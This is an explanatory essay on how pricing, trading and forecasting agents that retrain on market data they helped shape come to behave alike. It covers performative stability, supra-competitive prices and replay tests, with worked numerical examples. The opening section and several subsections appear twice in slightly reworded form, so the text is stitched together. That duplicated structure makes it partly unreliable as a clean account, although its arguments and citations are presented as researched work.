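# How agents that learn from the same market's results become alike

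## What the loop is and why agents in one market can grow alike

Many firms let computer programs make routine decisions, such as what rent to ask for a flat, how many shares to buy or how to word a product description. Here, "agent" means any program that sets prices, trades, predicts or generates content, and that its owner updates from results. The owner usually does this by retraining, which means fitting the agent again on newer data and putting the new version to use. When a market has several agents, each one learns partly from prices, sales or texts that it and its rivals produced together. Over many rounds, the agents may come to behave alike without anyone arranging it. Economists worry about this because sellers who never talk might still end up charging what a cartel would charge. Computer scientists came to the subject by asking what happens when a predictive model changes the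 thing it predicts.

The loop runs like this:

1. The agents act. They post prices, place orders or publish content.
2. The market turns these actions into results, such as sales, profits and share prices.
3. The results enter a shared record, meaning the body of market results from which several agents learn.
4. The owners retrain their agents on the record, and the agents act again.

Agents can share a record even when each sees only its own data. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, model firms that each keep only their own prices and sales. A firm fits a demand curve to that history, charges the price that looks most profitable, and adds the outcome to the history. The firm doesn't record its rival's price, but that price affected the sales it does record, so the two firms' private histories partly reflect the same past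 events. In a stock market the sharing is more direct, since every investor can download the same past prices.

Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome that people later judge it by. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace concern about this effect to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy it described.

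### A market with two sellers

Prices make the clearest running example. Suppose two sellers have zero costs, and each sells

10 − 2 × own price + 1 × rival's price

units per period. A seller who raises its price by 1 loses two units of sales, and it gains one unit when the rival raises its price by 1.

A seller that charges p while its rival charges r earns p(10 − 2p + r). With r held fixed, this profit peaks where 10 − 4p + r = 0, so the best reply to r is p = (10 + r)/4. At the Nash price, neither seller gains by changing its price alone, so each is charging its best reply to the other. Setting p = r gives 4p = 10 + p, so p = 10/3, or about 3.33. Each seller then sells 20/3 units and earns 200/9, about 22.2.

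The monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit. If both charge p, each sells 10 − p units and earns p(10 − p), which peaks at p = 5. At that price, each sells 5 units and earns 25.

Both sellers earn more when they both charge 5 than when they both charge 3.33, but at 5 each can earn more by undercutting the other. The best reply to 5 is 3.75, and a seller who drops to it alone earns about 28.1 while the other's profit falls to 18.75. A price above the Nash price is called supra-competitive however the sellers reached it, for example by agreement, by threats, or through a mistake in their statistics.

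### Settling, growing alike and doing well

An agent settles when its successive versions stop changing. Agents homogenise when they become more similar to each other. Either can happen without the other.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives an example of agents that grow alike but may never settle on fixed predictions. A platform predicts how long people will watch a video, and the prediction affects watch time because the platform displays promising videos more prominently. In the model, average watch time equals a part that reflects the video's quality plus some fraction of the platform's prediction. Suppose the fraction is one half, and two such platforms, with separate but similar audiences, start from predictions of 10 minutes and 2 minutes. Each round of retraining halves the gap between them, from 8 minutes to 4, then 2, then 1. The gap shrinks at that pace even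 if tastes keep shifting, so the platforms can agree closely while both keep revising their forecasts.

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) describes a less stable case, with hedge funds as the motivating example: they forecast a price and move it by trading on their forecasts. If all the agents start from the same model and update at the same pace, their models remain identical in every round. When their combined influence on the price exceeds a threshold that depends on that pace, their shared path becomes chaotic in the mathematical sense, and the models never settle.

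*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) describes the opposite case, in which agents settle and stay different. Users move towards whichever service predicts them best, and each service retrains on the users it has. One simulation starts two services with identical models and an equal share of each of three user groups. After a slight disturbance, one service becomes a little better for some group, receives more of that group's data, and improves for it further, until every group has moved entirely to one service or the other. Dean and colleagues prove that, apart from a fragile special case, each group uses only one service in every stable outcome.

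A stable outcome can be much worse for users than the best one, as a version of an example by Dean and colleagues with round numbers shows. Suppose there are two services, 40% of users have taste 0, 40% have taste 1 and 20% have taste 3, and a user's loss is the squared distance between their taste and the setting of the service they use. The best arrangement has one service at 0.5 and the other at 3, with an average loss of 0.2. But the services can also settle at 0 and about 1.67, where the average loss is about 0.53 and no group would gain by switching. A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged because it is already the best fit to the data its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a model to an echo chamber. A better model may exist, but nothing in the data indicates what it is.

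In pricing, an outcome that is good for sellers can be bad for their customers. Two sellers who both settle at a price of 5 are just as alike as two who both settle at 3.33, but customers are better off at 3.33. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, simulate sellers who ignore each other's prices. With the same demand and the same learning rule, one run ends near the Nash price and another near the monopoly price.

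### Four sources of similarity

Observers who find that two agents behave alike will be tempted to blame the loop. There are at least three other explanations.

Agents can be alike before they learn anything from a market, because they may have started from the same model or from closely related ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wrong answers of hundreds of models. Two from Meta, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Models also tended to agree more when they shared a developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. In the freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), where language models choose on behalf of shippers, the agents agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, before they could have learned from any results. Once prices, capacities and ratings began to respond,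 how long the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on the mix of models.

Models from different developers can resemble each other too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. I would discount the 0.77 somewhat. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster misses it in the same direction, so part of the correlation comes from unlikely outcomes rather than from similarity between the models.

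## What the loop is and why agents in one market can grow alike

Many firms let computer programs make routine decisions, such as what rent to ask for a flat, how many shares to buy or how to word a product description. Here, an "agent" is any program that sets prices, trades, predicts or generates content, and that its owner updates from results. The owner usually does this by retraining, which means fitting the agent again on newer data and using the new version. In a market with several agents, each one learns partly from prices, sales or texts that it and its rivals produced together. Over many rounds, the agents may come to behave alike although nobody arranged it. Economists worry about this because sellers who never talk to each other might still end up charging what a cartel would charge. Computer scientists came to the subject by asking what happens to a predictive model that changes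 the thing it predicts.

The loop runs like this:

1. The agents act. They post prices, place orders or publish content.
2. The market turns these actions into results, such as sales, profits and share prices.
3. The results enter a shared record, meaning the body of market results from which several agents learn.
4. The owners retrain their agents on the record, and the agents act again.

Agents can learn from a shared record even when each sees only its own data. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, model firms that each learn only from their own prices and sales. A firm fits a demand curve to that history, charges the price that looks most profitable, and adds the outcome to the history. The history doesn't include the rival's price, but that price affected the firm's sales, so the two firms' separate histories partly reflect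 the same events. Investors in a stock market share a record more directly, since they can all look up the same past prices.

Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome later used to judge it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy it described.

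### A market with two sellers

Suppose two sellers have zero costs, and each sells

10 − 2 × own price + 1 × rival's price

units per period. A seller who raises its price by 1 loses two units of sales, and it gains one unit when the rival raises its price by 1.

A seller that charges p while its rival charges r earns p(10 − 2p + r). For a given r, this profit peaks where 10 − 4p + r = 0, so the best reply to r is p = (10 + r)/4. At the Nash price, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, so each is charging its best reply to the other. Setting p = r gives 4p = 10 + p, so p = 10/3, or about 3.33. Each seller then sells 20/3 units and earns 200/9, or about 22.2.

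The monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit. If both charge p, each sells 10 − p units and earns p(10 − p), which peaks at p = 5. At that price, each sells 5 units and earns 25.

Both sellers earn more when they both charge 5 than when they both charge 3.33, but each could gain by cutting its price alone. The best reply to 5 is 3.75, and a seller who drops to it alone earns about 28.1 while the other's earnings fall to 18.75. Economists call any price above the Nash price supra-competitive. The term describes only the level of the price, which the sellers may have reached by agreement, by threats, or through a mistake in their statistics.

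### Settling, growing alike and doing well

Agents settle when they stop changing from one version to the next. They homogenise when they become more similar to each other. Either can happen without the other.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, describes models that can grow alike without settling. A platform predicts how long people will watch a video and displays promising videos more prominently, so the prediction affects watch time. In Hardt's model, average watch time equals a part that reflects the video's quality plus a multiple of the platform's prediction. If the multiple is one half, and two such platforms with separate but similar audiences start from predictions of 10 minutes and 2 minutes, each round of retraining halves the gap between them, from 8 minutes to 4, then 2, then 1. The gap shrinks at that pace even if tastes keep shifting, so the platforms can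 agree closely while both keep revising their predictions.

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) describes a less stable case, with agents such as hedge funds that forecast a price and move it by trading on their forecasts. If all the agents start from the same model and update at the same rate, their models remain identical in every round. If their combined influence on the price is also large enough at that rate, the models can become chaotic in the mathematical sense, so that they never settle even though they stay identical.

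*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) describes the opposite case, in which agents settle and stay different. Users move towards whichever service predicts them best, and each service retrains on the users it has. One simulation starts two services with an equal share of each of three user groups, so both fit the same model. After a slight disturbance, one service becomes a little better for some group, receives more of that group's data, and improves for it further, until every group has gone over entirely to one service or the other. Dean and colleagues prove that, apart from a fragile special case, each group uses only one service in every stable outcome.

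Dean and colleagues construct a market that can settle on a poor outcome. In a version with round numbers, 40% of users have taste 0, 40% have taste 1 and 20% have taste 3, and a user's loss is the squared distance between their taste and the setting of the service they use. The best arrangement has one service at 0.5 and the other at 3, with an average loss of 0.2. But the services can also settle at 0 and about 1.67, where the average loss is about 0.53 and no group would gain by switching. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a performatively stable model to an echo chamber. Retraining leaves such a model unchanged because it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, and nothing in that data would point to a better model if one existed.

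A pricing outcome can be good for sellers and bad for their customers. Two sellers who settle at a price of 5 are just as stable and alike as two who settle at 3.33, but their customers pay more. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) simulates sellers who ignore each other's prices. With the same demand and learning rule, one run ends near the Nash price and another near the monopoly price.

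### Four sources of similarity

Anyone who finds two agents behaving alike in a market will be tempted to blame the loop. There are at least three other explanations.

Agents can be alike before they learn anything from a market, because they may have started from the same model or closely related ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wrong answers of hundreds of models. Two from Meta, one apparently built on a sibling of the other, agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. Models generally agreed more when they shared a developer or base architecture, or were similar in size. In the freight market of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), where language models act for the shippers, the agents already agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, before they had any results to learn from. Once prices, capacities and ratings began to respond, how long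 the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions rather than on the mix of models.

Models from different developers can resemble each other too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This figure probably overstates how similar the models are, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster misses it in the same direction. Still, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that adjusts for accuracy, also finds that errors grow more alike as models become more capable, though it offers only a preliminary explanation.

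Agents can also become alike because they share a target, provided they all reach it. If a problem has one best answer, competent agents will find it by whatever route and look as if they had copied each other. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) sets a range of standard learning programs against each other in a market where the cheapest seller takes all the customers. The programs differ a good deal in method and in how much they observe, yet most of the pairings end up at or near the competitive price. The clearest exception is a rule called UCB, which favours options that have paid well or that it has seldom tried. Two copies of UCB kept prices close to the ceiling.

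Agents can also become alike through copying or selection of whatever earned most. In *Evolving Rules*, Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025) let firms switch between decision rules according to past profits, and show that if no new rules are introduced, all firms eventually use the same one. The outcome depends on which rule wins. Firms that reply optimally to each other reach the Nash outcome, while firms that imitate the top earner can end up competing harder than that. In the two-seller market, if both sellers charge 3.33, each earns 22.2. If one then cuts its price to 3, its profit slips to 22.0, but its rival's falls to 21.1. The price-cutter is now the top earner, so the rival copies the cut. Such imitation can lower the price as far as 2.5, where neither seller can get ahead of the other by changing its price. Human players may not keep competing this hard. In the 1,200-period experiment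 of *From Imitation to Collusion*, subjects who could see one another's profits became highly competitive within 50 periods, but began to drift into collusion some time after period 100.

The remaining source of similarity is the feedback loop itself, in which agents learn from a record they have changed. Suppose the two sellers' prices happen to have risen and fallen together by equal amounts. A seller who looks only at its own file sees sales drop by one unit when its price rises by 1, because the rival's matching rise gives back one of the two units lost. The seller concludes that demand is 10 − p and charges 5, the monopoly price. The sellers don't have to coordinate their prices beforehand. Baek and colleagues start their firms with independent random prices and show that, if these are fairly close together and on the same side of the Nash price, the firms' first adjustments all go in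 the same direction. Those adjustments create a correlation in every firm's file that then persists.

### The replay test

To find out how much of the agents' similarity is due to the loop, one can retrain each agent on a fixed record that none of them could influence, then compare the results with what the same agents did in the live market. Any similarity that remains on the fixed record is not due to the loop.

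Hardt's two platforms grow alike while they retrain on data that their own predictions have changed. Their common target produces the agreement, and the feedback slows it down. When both train on a fixed record of watch times instead, they agree after a single round, whereas with live data that round only halves the gap between them.

The result is different for the sellers. If the fixed record contains independent random prices that average 3 for both, each seller correctly finds that it loses two units of sales per unit of price. It includes the effect of the rival's average price in the constant, fits 13 − 2p, and charges 3.25. In the live market, a theorem of Baek and colleagues shows that sellers who start from the same average of 3 approach 5, provided that the initial variation is small and the process runs for a long time. The loop made the sellers' prices move together and raised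 their common price from just below the Nash price to the monopoly price. It did not make their price levels equal, since those match in both cases. A test that measured only the gap between the sellers would therefore have missed the increase.

Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, roughly reverses the test by holding the trading algorithms fixed while the price record keeps changing. This matters because an algorithm can act differently without retraining when it reads new prices. In one calculation, the precision with which prices reveal investors' private information falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when some investors first deploy a stronger algorithm, and to 2.07 after retraining. About half of the fall comes before anyone has learned from the altered prices. In one example, much of the further loss comes from investors who never bought the stronger algorithm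 but retrained on prices that others had changed. These figures measure what prices reveal, not how similar the traders are, but they separate the effect of a new algorithm from the effect of the loop.

The hard part of a replay test in a real market is finding a neutral record. Last year's data are unsuitable if earlier versions of the same agents were already trading, because the loop has already influenced the data. Data from before the agents arrived are safer, though the market may have changed since then. Prices that an experimenter sets at random avoid both problems, if a firm is willing to pay for them.

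## Retraining on data that the models themselves have changed

The theory of the loop begins with one model that has no rivals. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants and charges those it scores as risky a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes some of them more likely to default, so the bank's next batch of data partly reflects its own scores. An earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this with a distribution map, which assigns to each possible model the distribution of data that results from using it. Under this map, using the same model twice produces the same distribution, whatever the bank did in between.

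Write L(a, b) for the average loss of model a on the data that model b produces. There are then two ways for a model m to be the best one:

- m is performatively stable, as defined earlier, if L(m, m) ≤ L(a, m) for every other model a.
- m is performatively optimal if L(m, m) ≤ L(a, a) for every other model a. No alternative does better on the data that the alternative itself would produce.

An owner can check whether a model is stable by collecting current data and refitting the model. It is much harder to check whether the model is optimal, because current data generally contain no information about how another model would perform once in use.

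Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin. In one numerical version, the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.2θ when the forecast is 0.5 + θ, so a higher forecast makes heads more likely. The stable forecast is 62.5%, and the coin then lands heads 62.5% of the time. The optimal forecast is about 66.7%, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. This forecast has a lower expected error despite overstating the chance of heads, because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" for fitting the current data and "steering" for moving the data to where prediction is easier. Retraining involves only learning, so if the owner installed the optimal forecast and then refitted, the forecast would drop to 63.3%, and further rounds would bring it down toward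 62.5%.

### When retraining settles

A stable model does not always exist. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a public forecast can come true after people have reacted to it. The argument, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell it, assumes that forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1 and that the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Plotting the outcome against the forecast then gives a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side. This curve must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

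A jump in the curve can break this guarantee. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Then no forecast comes true, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Such jumps are common where people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Data from Wisconsin show a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff.

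Where a stable model does exist, retraining still has to reach it. The condition that Perdomo and colleagues prove involves three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance between two data sets is the average distance by which one would have to shift the points of one to obtain the other.
- The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as a model moves away from the best fit.
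- The smoothness s measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters move.

Retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/s. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The slopes of the loss on those data then differ by at most sεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the two best fits differ by at most sεd/γ. If ε < γ/s, then sε/γ is below one, so each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and all starting models converge to the same point.

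For a forecast of a single number with squared loss, γ and s are equal, so the condition reduces to ε < 1, which means the outcome has to move by less than one unit when the forecast moves by one unit.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. If the loss is linear, the model can jump between −1 and 1 forever, however weak its influence on the data. When the loss does curve and changes only gradually with the data, stable and optimal models lie within a distance proportional to ε/γ of each other, so weak feedback also limits how much an owner loses by accepting a stable model instead of an optimal one.

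There is little evidence from real deployments. Perdomo and colleagues take real credit records and add a formula for how applicants would change their details in response to a score. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), most experiments in the field similarly combine real data with assumed responses. A firm that deploys a model observes only the reaction to that model, which may take years to appear because people don't often reapply for loans.

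### Strong feedback and the stable signal

A large platform may have far more influence than this condition allows. Hardt shows that retraining can settle even then, if the outcome also contains a signal that the model doesn't affect. In the watch-time example, that signal is the quality of the video.

Let f\* be the stable signal, α > 0 its strength and β the strength of the feedback. If the platform uses prediction f(t) in round t, average watch time is αf\* + βf(t). The owner then fits a new prediction by squared loss plus a penalty δ times the square of the prediction. Adding such a penalty is called regularisation. If average watch time is m, the value a that minimises (a − m)² + δa² is m/(1 + δ), which gives

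f(t+1) = (αf\* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ).

The prediction stops changing at αf\*/(1 + δ − β). Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to that point by β/(1 + δ), so retraining converges from any starting point if and only if |β| < 1 + δ.

Without the penalty, feedback of β = 1 leaves no stable prediction, because watch time always exceeds the prediction by αf\*. With stronger feedback, the predictions grow at an increasing rate. If αf\* is 4 minutes and β is 3, a first prediction of 1 minute leads to 7, then 25, then 79. A penalty of δ = 5 changes the multiplier from 3 to one half, and the predictions settle at 1.33 minutes. The penalty shrinks every new prediction before the platform acts on it, which weakens the feedback in the next round. Regularisation, which statisticians normally use to stop a model from fitting noise, here limits the model's influence on its own data.

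With the penalty, retraining settles, but on a model whose predictions are inaccurate. When the platform predicts 1.33 minutes, people watch for 8. For a video with twice the quality signal, it predicts 2.67 minutes and people watch for 16. With feedback this strong, retraining still recovers the order of the videos, which is useful, but every prediction is too low by a factor of six. The settled model is also not performatively stable for the original squared loss, because refitting without the penalty would change it immediately. Hardt's formula for recovering the point that would be stable without the penalty gives −2 minutes in this example, which satisfies the equation but is impossible as a watch time.

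If the platform needs only that order, it can rescale its predictions to a fixed size after each round. Hardt proves that the rescaled predictions approach the stable signal however strong the positive feedback is, unless they start exactly opposite to it. When the feedback is nine times as strong as the signal, the proof guarantees that a measure based on the angle between predictions and signal improves by at least 10% each round.

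The update rule also explains why the gap between the two video platforms halved each round. Subtracting one platform's update from the other's removes the signal they share and leaves the old gap multiplied by β/(1 + δ), which was one half in that example. Even if the feedback and the signal change over time and differ between kinds of video, any difference that comes from the starting models shrinks geometrically as long as this factor always stays below some fixed number less than one.

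An owner can use the same algebra to measure the feedback loop. Suppose that, without a penalty, successive predictions are 10, 7 and 5.5. The second change is half the first, so β is one half, the signal contributes 2, and the stable prediction is 4. The owner could adopt that prediction without further retraining. But the calculation fails if the signal shifted between rounds, and it assumes that each refit finds the exact best prediction from unlimited data. Hardt extends the convergence result to some non-linear responses and to language models retrained partly on generated text.

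### Several learners

When there are several learners, each learner's data depend on all of their models. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, distinguish two kinds of equilibrium. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each player's model is the best fit to the data that all the current models jointly produce. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could lower its loss by changing its model, counting the effect of that change on its own data. A player's incentive to change its model comes partly from fitting the present data better and partly from changing the data, and performative stability requires only the first part to be zero.

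In the two-seller market, ignoring the effect of price on sales can lead to an outcome far from the Nash equilibrium. Suppose each seller treats last period's sales as fixed and looks for the price that would earn the most from them. As long as sales are positive, a higher price always looks better. The only performatively stable equilibrium has both sellers charging 10 and selling nothing, while the Nash price is 3.33. Real sellers know that higher prices reduce their sales, though they may misjudge by how much.

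Narang and colleagues also extend the convergence condition to several players. Each player has a number that combines sensitivity, smoothness and curvature as before, and retraining converges if the square root of the sum of these numbers' squares is below 1. The condition becomes harder to meet as players join. For three players with a value of 0.5 each, the result is about 0.87, so retraining converges. A fourth player with the same value raises it to exactly 1, so convergence is no longer guaranteed.

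Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, show that this condition can be too strict because it does not account for which agents affect which. They put the influences in a matrix, where the entry for agents i and j bounds how far i's best fit moves when j's model moves by one unit. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks per round in the long run. If it is below one, retraining converges to a unique equilibrium from any start. For example, if four agents form a ring and each responds only to its neighbour, with strength 0.5, a disturbance halves at every step. The spectral radius is therefore 0.5, and retraining converges although the older test fails. The equilibrium fixes each agent's final model, but these models can still differ from one another.

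Mahrous and Di Pietro construct noisy markets above the threshold of one in which every learner with only local information accumulates losses in proportion to time, at least for a period that is longer in markets closer to the threshold. In some other markets above the threshold, forecasts settle if the learner adjusts them in smaller steps. Suppose a single forecaster faces an outcome of 10 − 1.5 × forecast. Full retraining multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by −1.5 each round, so the forecasts swing more and more widely. If the forecaster moves only halfway to the latest outcome, the multiplier is −0.25 and the forecasts settle. Smaller steps work here because the forecast is self-defeating. When a forecast is self-fulfilling and β exceeds one, they only slow its movement away from the stable value.

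In practice a firm rarely knows the constants in any of these conditions. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) instead measures how much the slope of each player's loss changes between rounds, then adjusts the losses until retraining converges. This resembles Hardt's penalty, and here too a model that is stable under the adjusted loss may not be stable under the original one.

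### Hedge funds that forecast one price

Piliouras and Yu model hedge funds that all forecast the same price from the same features, using non-negative weights that add up to one. The feedback is self-defeating because each fund's forecasts push the price in the opposite direction. The size of that push depends on the fund's influence, which can represent its capital. After each round, every fund shifts weight towards the features that would have reduced its squared error.

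At the stable point, all the funds hold the same model. They minimise the same loss on the same data over the same set of models, and if no feature is redundant, that problem has only one solution, so even funds with very different amounts of capital end up with the same weights. Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some technical conditions, the funds reach this point from different starting weights and with different learning rates, as long as the rates are small enough.

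When the rates are too large for the funds' combined influence, the funds overshoot. In a simulated case with two features, the stable weight on the first feature is 0.7. If all the funds currently give it weight p, their next weight is

p / (p + (1 − p) × exp(u(p − 0.7))), with u = 20 × learning rate × (1 + combined influence).

With a learning rate of 0.05 and a combined influence of 14, u is 15. Starting from 0.2, the weight goes to 0.998, 0.838, 0.394, 0.985 and 0.472. The funds produced the error together, and they all correct it at once. A local calculation with this formula indicates that 0.7 stops attracting nearby weights when the combined influence passes about 8.5. Halving the learning rate raises that limit to about 18. Piliouras and Yu prove that enough new funds will push the market into the chaos described earlier, however small the fixed learning rate.

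Their proof of chaos starts all the funds from the same model, so by itself it doesn't show whether different funds would grow alike. In the simulated market, each fund can be described by the logarithm of the ratio between its two weights. The price's reaction to the funds as a group changes this number equally for all of them, so it doesn't affect the gap between any two. Only each fund's correction for its own weights changes the gap, and at a learning rate of 0.05 it narrows the gap every round. For two funds with equal influence that start with weights of 0.2 and 0.6, the gap falls from 1.79 to 1.39, 1.37 and 1.04, while both funds' weights keep swinging widely.

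### Stability on average

Farina and Perdomo prove a weaker kind of stability that holds for any number of players and any strength of influence. They assume that losses are bounded and that every player uses a no-regret method. A learner's regret is its total loss minus the loss of the best single model in hindsight on the same data, and a no-regret method is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero. If a past round is picked at random and every player uses its model from that round, the resulting mixture is approximately performatively stable. This means that no player could expect to do noticeably better, on the data that the mixture produces, by switching to one fixed model. The approximation improves the longer the players have been learning.

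In the example with the jump at one half, if the owner refits on the whole history instead of the last round, the forecasts approach one half, although the outcomes continue to switch between 0 and 1. The mixture of past forecasts is very nearly stable, even though no single forecast is.

This doesn't contradict the chaos theorem. The hedge funds keep their learning rate fixed, while Farina and Perdomo's gradient methods take ever smaller steps. Their theorem also concerns the whole history of models, so the latest models may still be changing. It doesn't require the players to become alike, because the mixture can contain rounds in which their models differed. A stable mixture may also be a poor one, since Farina and Perdomo cite earlier constructions in which the stable solution has the highest possible loss.

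### Two forecasters: an illustration

An example with invented numbers combines these results. Two agents forecast the same outcome, which equals 10 + β × their average forecast. Their first forecasts are 0 and 8, and in each round both agents move their forecasts halfway to the latest outcome.

| Round | Forecasts, β = 0.5 | Forecasts, β = 1.1 | Gap in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 8 | 0 and 8 | 8 |
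| 1 | 6 and 10 | 7.2 and 11.2 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 and 12 | 13.7 and 15.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 12.8 and 13.8 | 19.9 and 20.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 14.7 and 15.2 | 26.2 and 26.7 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.5, the only forecast that comes true is 20. Each round, the gap between the agents halves, but the distance from their average to 20 shrinks by only a quarter. After four rounds, they differ by 0.5 and are both about 5 too low. With β = 1.1, the gap shrinks just as quickly, but their forecasts rise without limit.

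The gap between the forecasts halves in both columns because both agents move halfway towards the same number, which cancels when one forecast is subtracted from the other. Under the replay test, a fixed record would halve the gap just as fast. Sharing a target makes the agents alike, while the feedback determines where their forecasts go. Measuring only their agreement therefore cannot distinguish the market that settles from the one that runs away.

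Agreement and stability don't guarantee accuracy. Suppose the owners forbid forecasts above 100. With β = 1.1, both agents climb to 100 and stay there, while the outcome is 120. Their forecast is performatively stable because 100 is the best forecast they are allowed to make on the data they produce, but it is 20 too low in every round after they reach 100.

The steady halving also depends on the agents moving at the same speed. If one moves only a tenth of the way each round, both still reach 20 when β is 0.5, but when β is 1.1, the faster agent pulls ahead and the gap eventually widens by about 1.7% a round.

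The agents in this example, like the hedge funds, also have the same information, the same loss and the same kind of model. Changing any of these can leave a lasting difference. On wet days, an agent that knows the weather can make a different forecast from one that doesn't. A shop that worries more about empty shelves than unsold stock will aim to stock more than the average demand, and its competitor may not. A model that can fit only straight lines will make different predictions from one that can fit curves, even on identical data.

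### What private data preserve

Narang and colleagues describe cases where learners share data and cases where each has its own. Mapping apps that forecast travel times all observe the same roads. Each ride-hailing platform sees demand for its own rides, although that demand also depends on its rivals' prices.

To see what separate data change, give each forecaster its own outcome. The first agent's outcome has a base of 10 and the second's a base of 14, perhaps because they serve different towns. Feedback has strength 0.5, and both agents again move halfway each round. Where they settle depends on whose forecasts affect which outcome:

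| What each agent learns from | Settled forecasts | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Its own outcome, which responds to the average forecast | 22 and 26 | 4 |
| Its own outcome, which responds only to its own forecast | 20 and 28 | 8 |
| Its own outcome, which responds only to the rival's forecast | 22.7 and 25.3 | 2.7 |
| The average of both outcomes, which respond to the average forecast | 24 and 24 | 0 |

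When both outcomes respond to the average forecast, the feedback adds the same amount to each, so the original difference of 4 remains. When each agent influences only its own outcome, the feedback doubles the difference, because the agent with the higher base also receives more feedback. When each agent influences its rival's outcome, the difference shrinks but does not disappear. Pooling the two records removes the difference, but each agent's forecast is then off by 2 for its own town.

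In all four cases, the starting forecasts have no effect on the result. Separate data preserve differences between the markets the agents learn from, but not between the agents' first models. Hardt's two platforms had separate audiences and still grew alike because the audiences were similar. The towns here keep their bases whatever the agents forecast, but when users can choose between services, their choices may make the services' data more different over time.

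## Sellers who estimate demand without seeing their rivals' prices

A seller knows that a higher price loses customers, but it has to estimate how many. Many firms do this from their own records alone, because rivals' prices are hard to collect or a simpler model is easier to run. Baek and colleagues use the name "estimate-then-optimise" for their firms' pricing rule, which was described earlier. If the fitted demand line is A − Bp, where p is the firm's price, and costs are zero, the price that appears to maximise profit is A/(2B).

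Statisticians call such a line misspecified because it has no term for rivals' prices. If a rival's price tends to rise when the seller's does, the estimated effect of the seller's own price also includes the effect of the rival's price. This error is called omitted-variable bias.

### How the bias changes the price

In the two-seller market, each seller sells 10 − 2 × own price + rival's price. Let k be how much higher the rival's price tends to be when the seller's own price is 1 higher, which is the covariance of the two prices divided by the variance of the seller's own price. If the seller fits a line to its sales using only its own price, the slope is −2 + k, because each increase of 1 in the rival's price adds one unit to the seller's sales.

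Suppose both sellers have charged an average of m, with the same k. The fitted line passes through their average price and average sales, and the price that looks best is

(10 + (1 − k)m) / (2(2 − k)).

The sellers stop changing their prices when this equals m, which happens at m = 10/(3 − k).

| k | Fitted line | Settled price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15 − 3p | 2.5 | 18.75 |
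| 0 | 13.33 − 2p | 3.33 | 22.2 |
| 0.5 | 12 − 1.5p | 4 | 24 |
| 1 | 10 − p | 5 | 25 |

If the prices vary independently, k is 0 and each seller finds the true slope, as in the replay test. Both sellers then reach the Nash price through repeated best replies to each other's average price. In the earlier example, where the sellers' prices rise and fall together by equal amounts, k is 1.

### Prices that can persist

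In 1975, the economist Alan Kirman wrote about firms learning their demand, and he later wrote about the equilibria that mistaken beliefs can produce. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt took up the problem in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (2015). According to Baek and colleagues, the method is to choose a target price and construct a short history, without random noise, that keeps the sellers there. The target can be below, at or above the Nash price.

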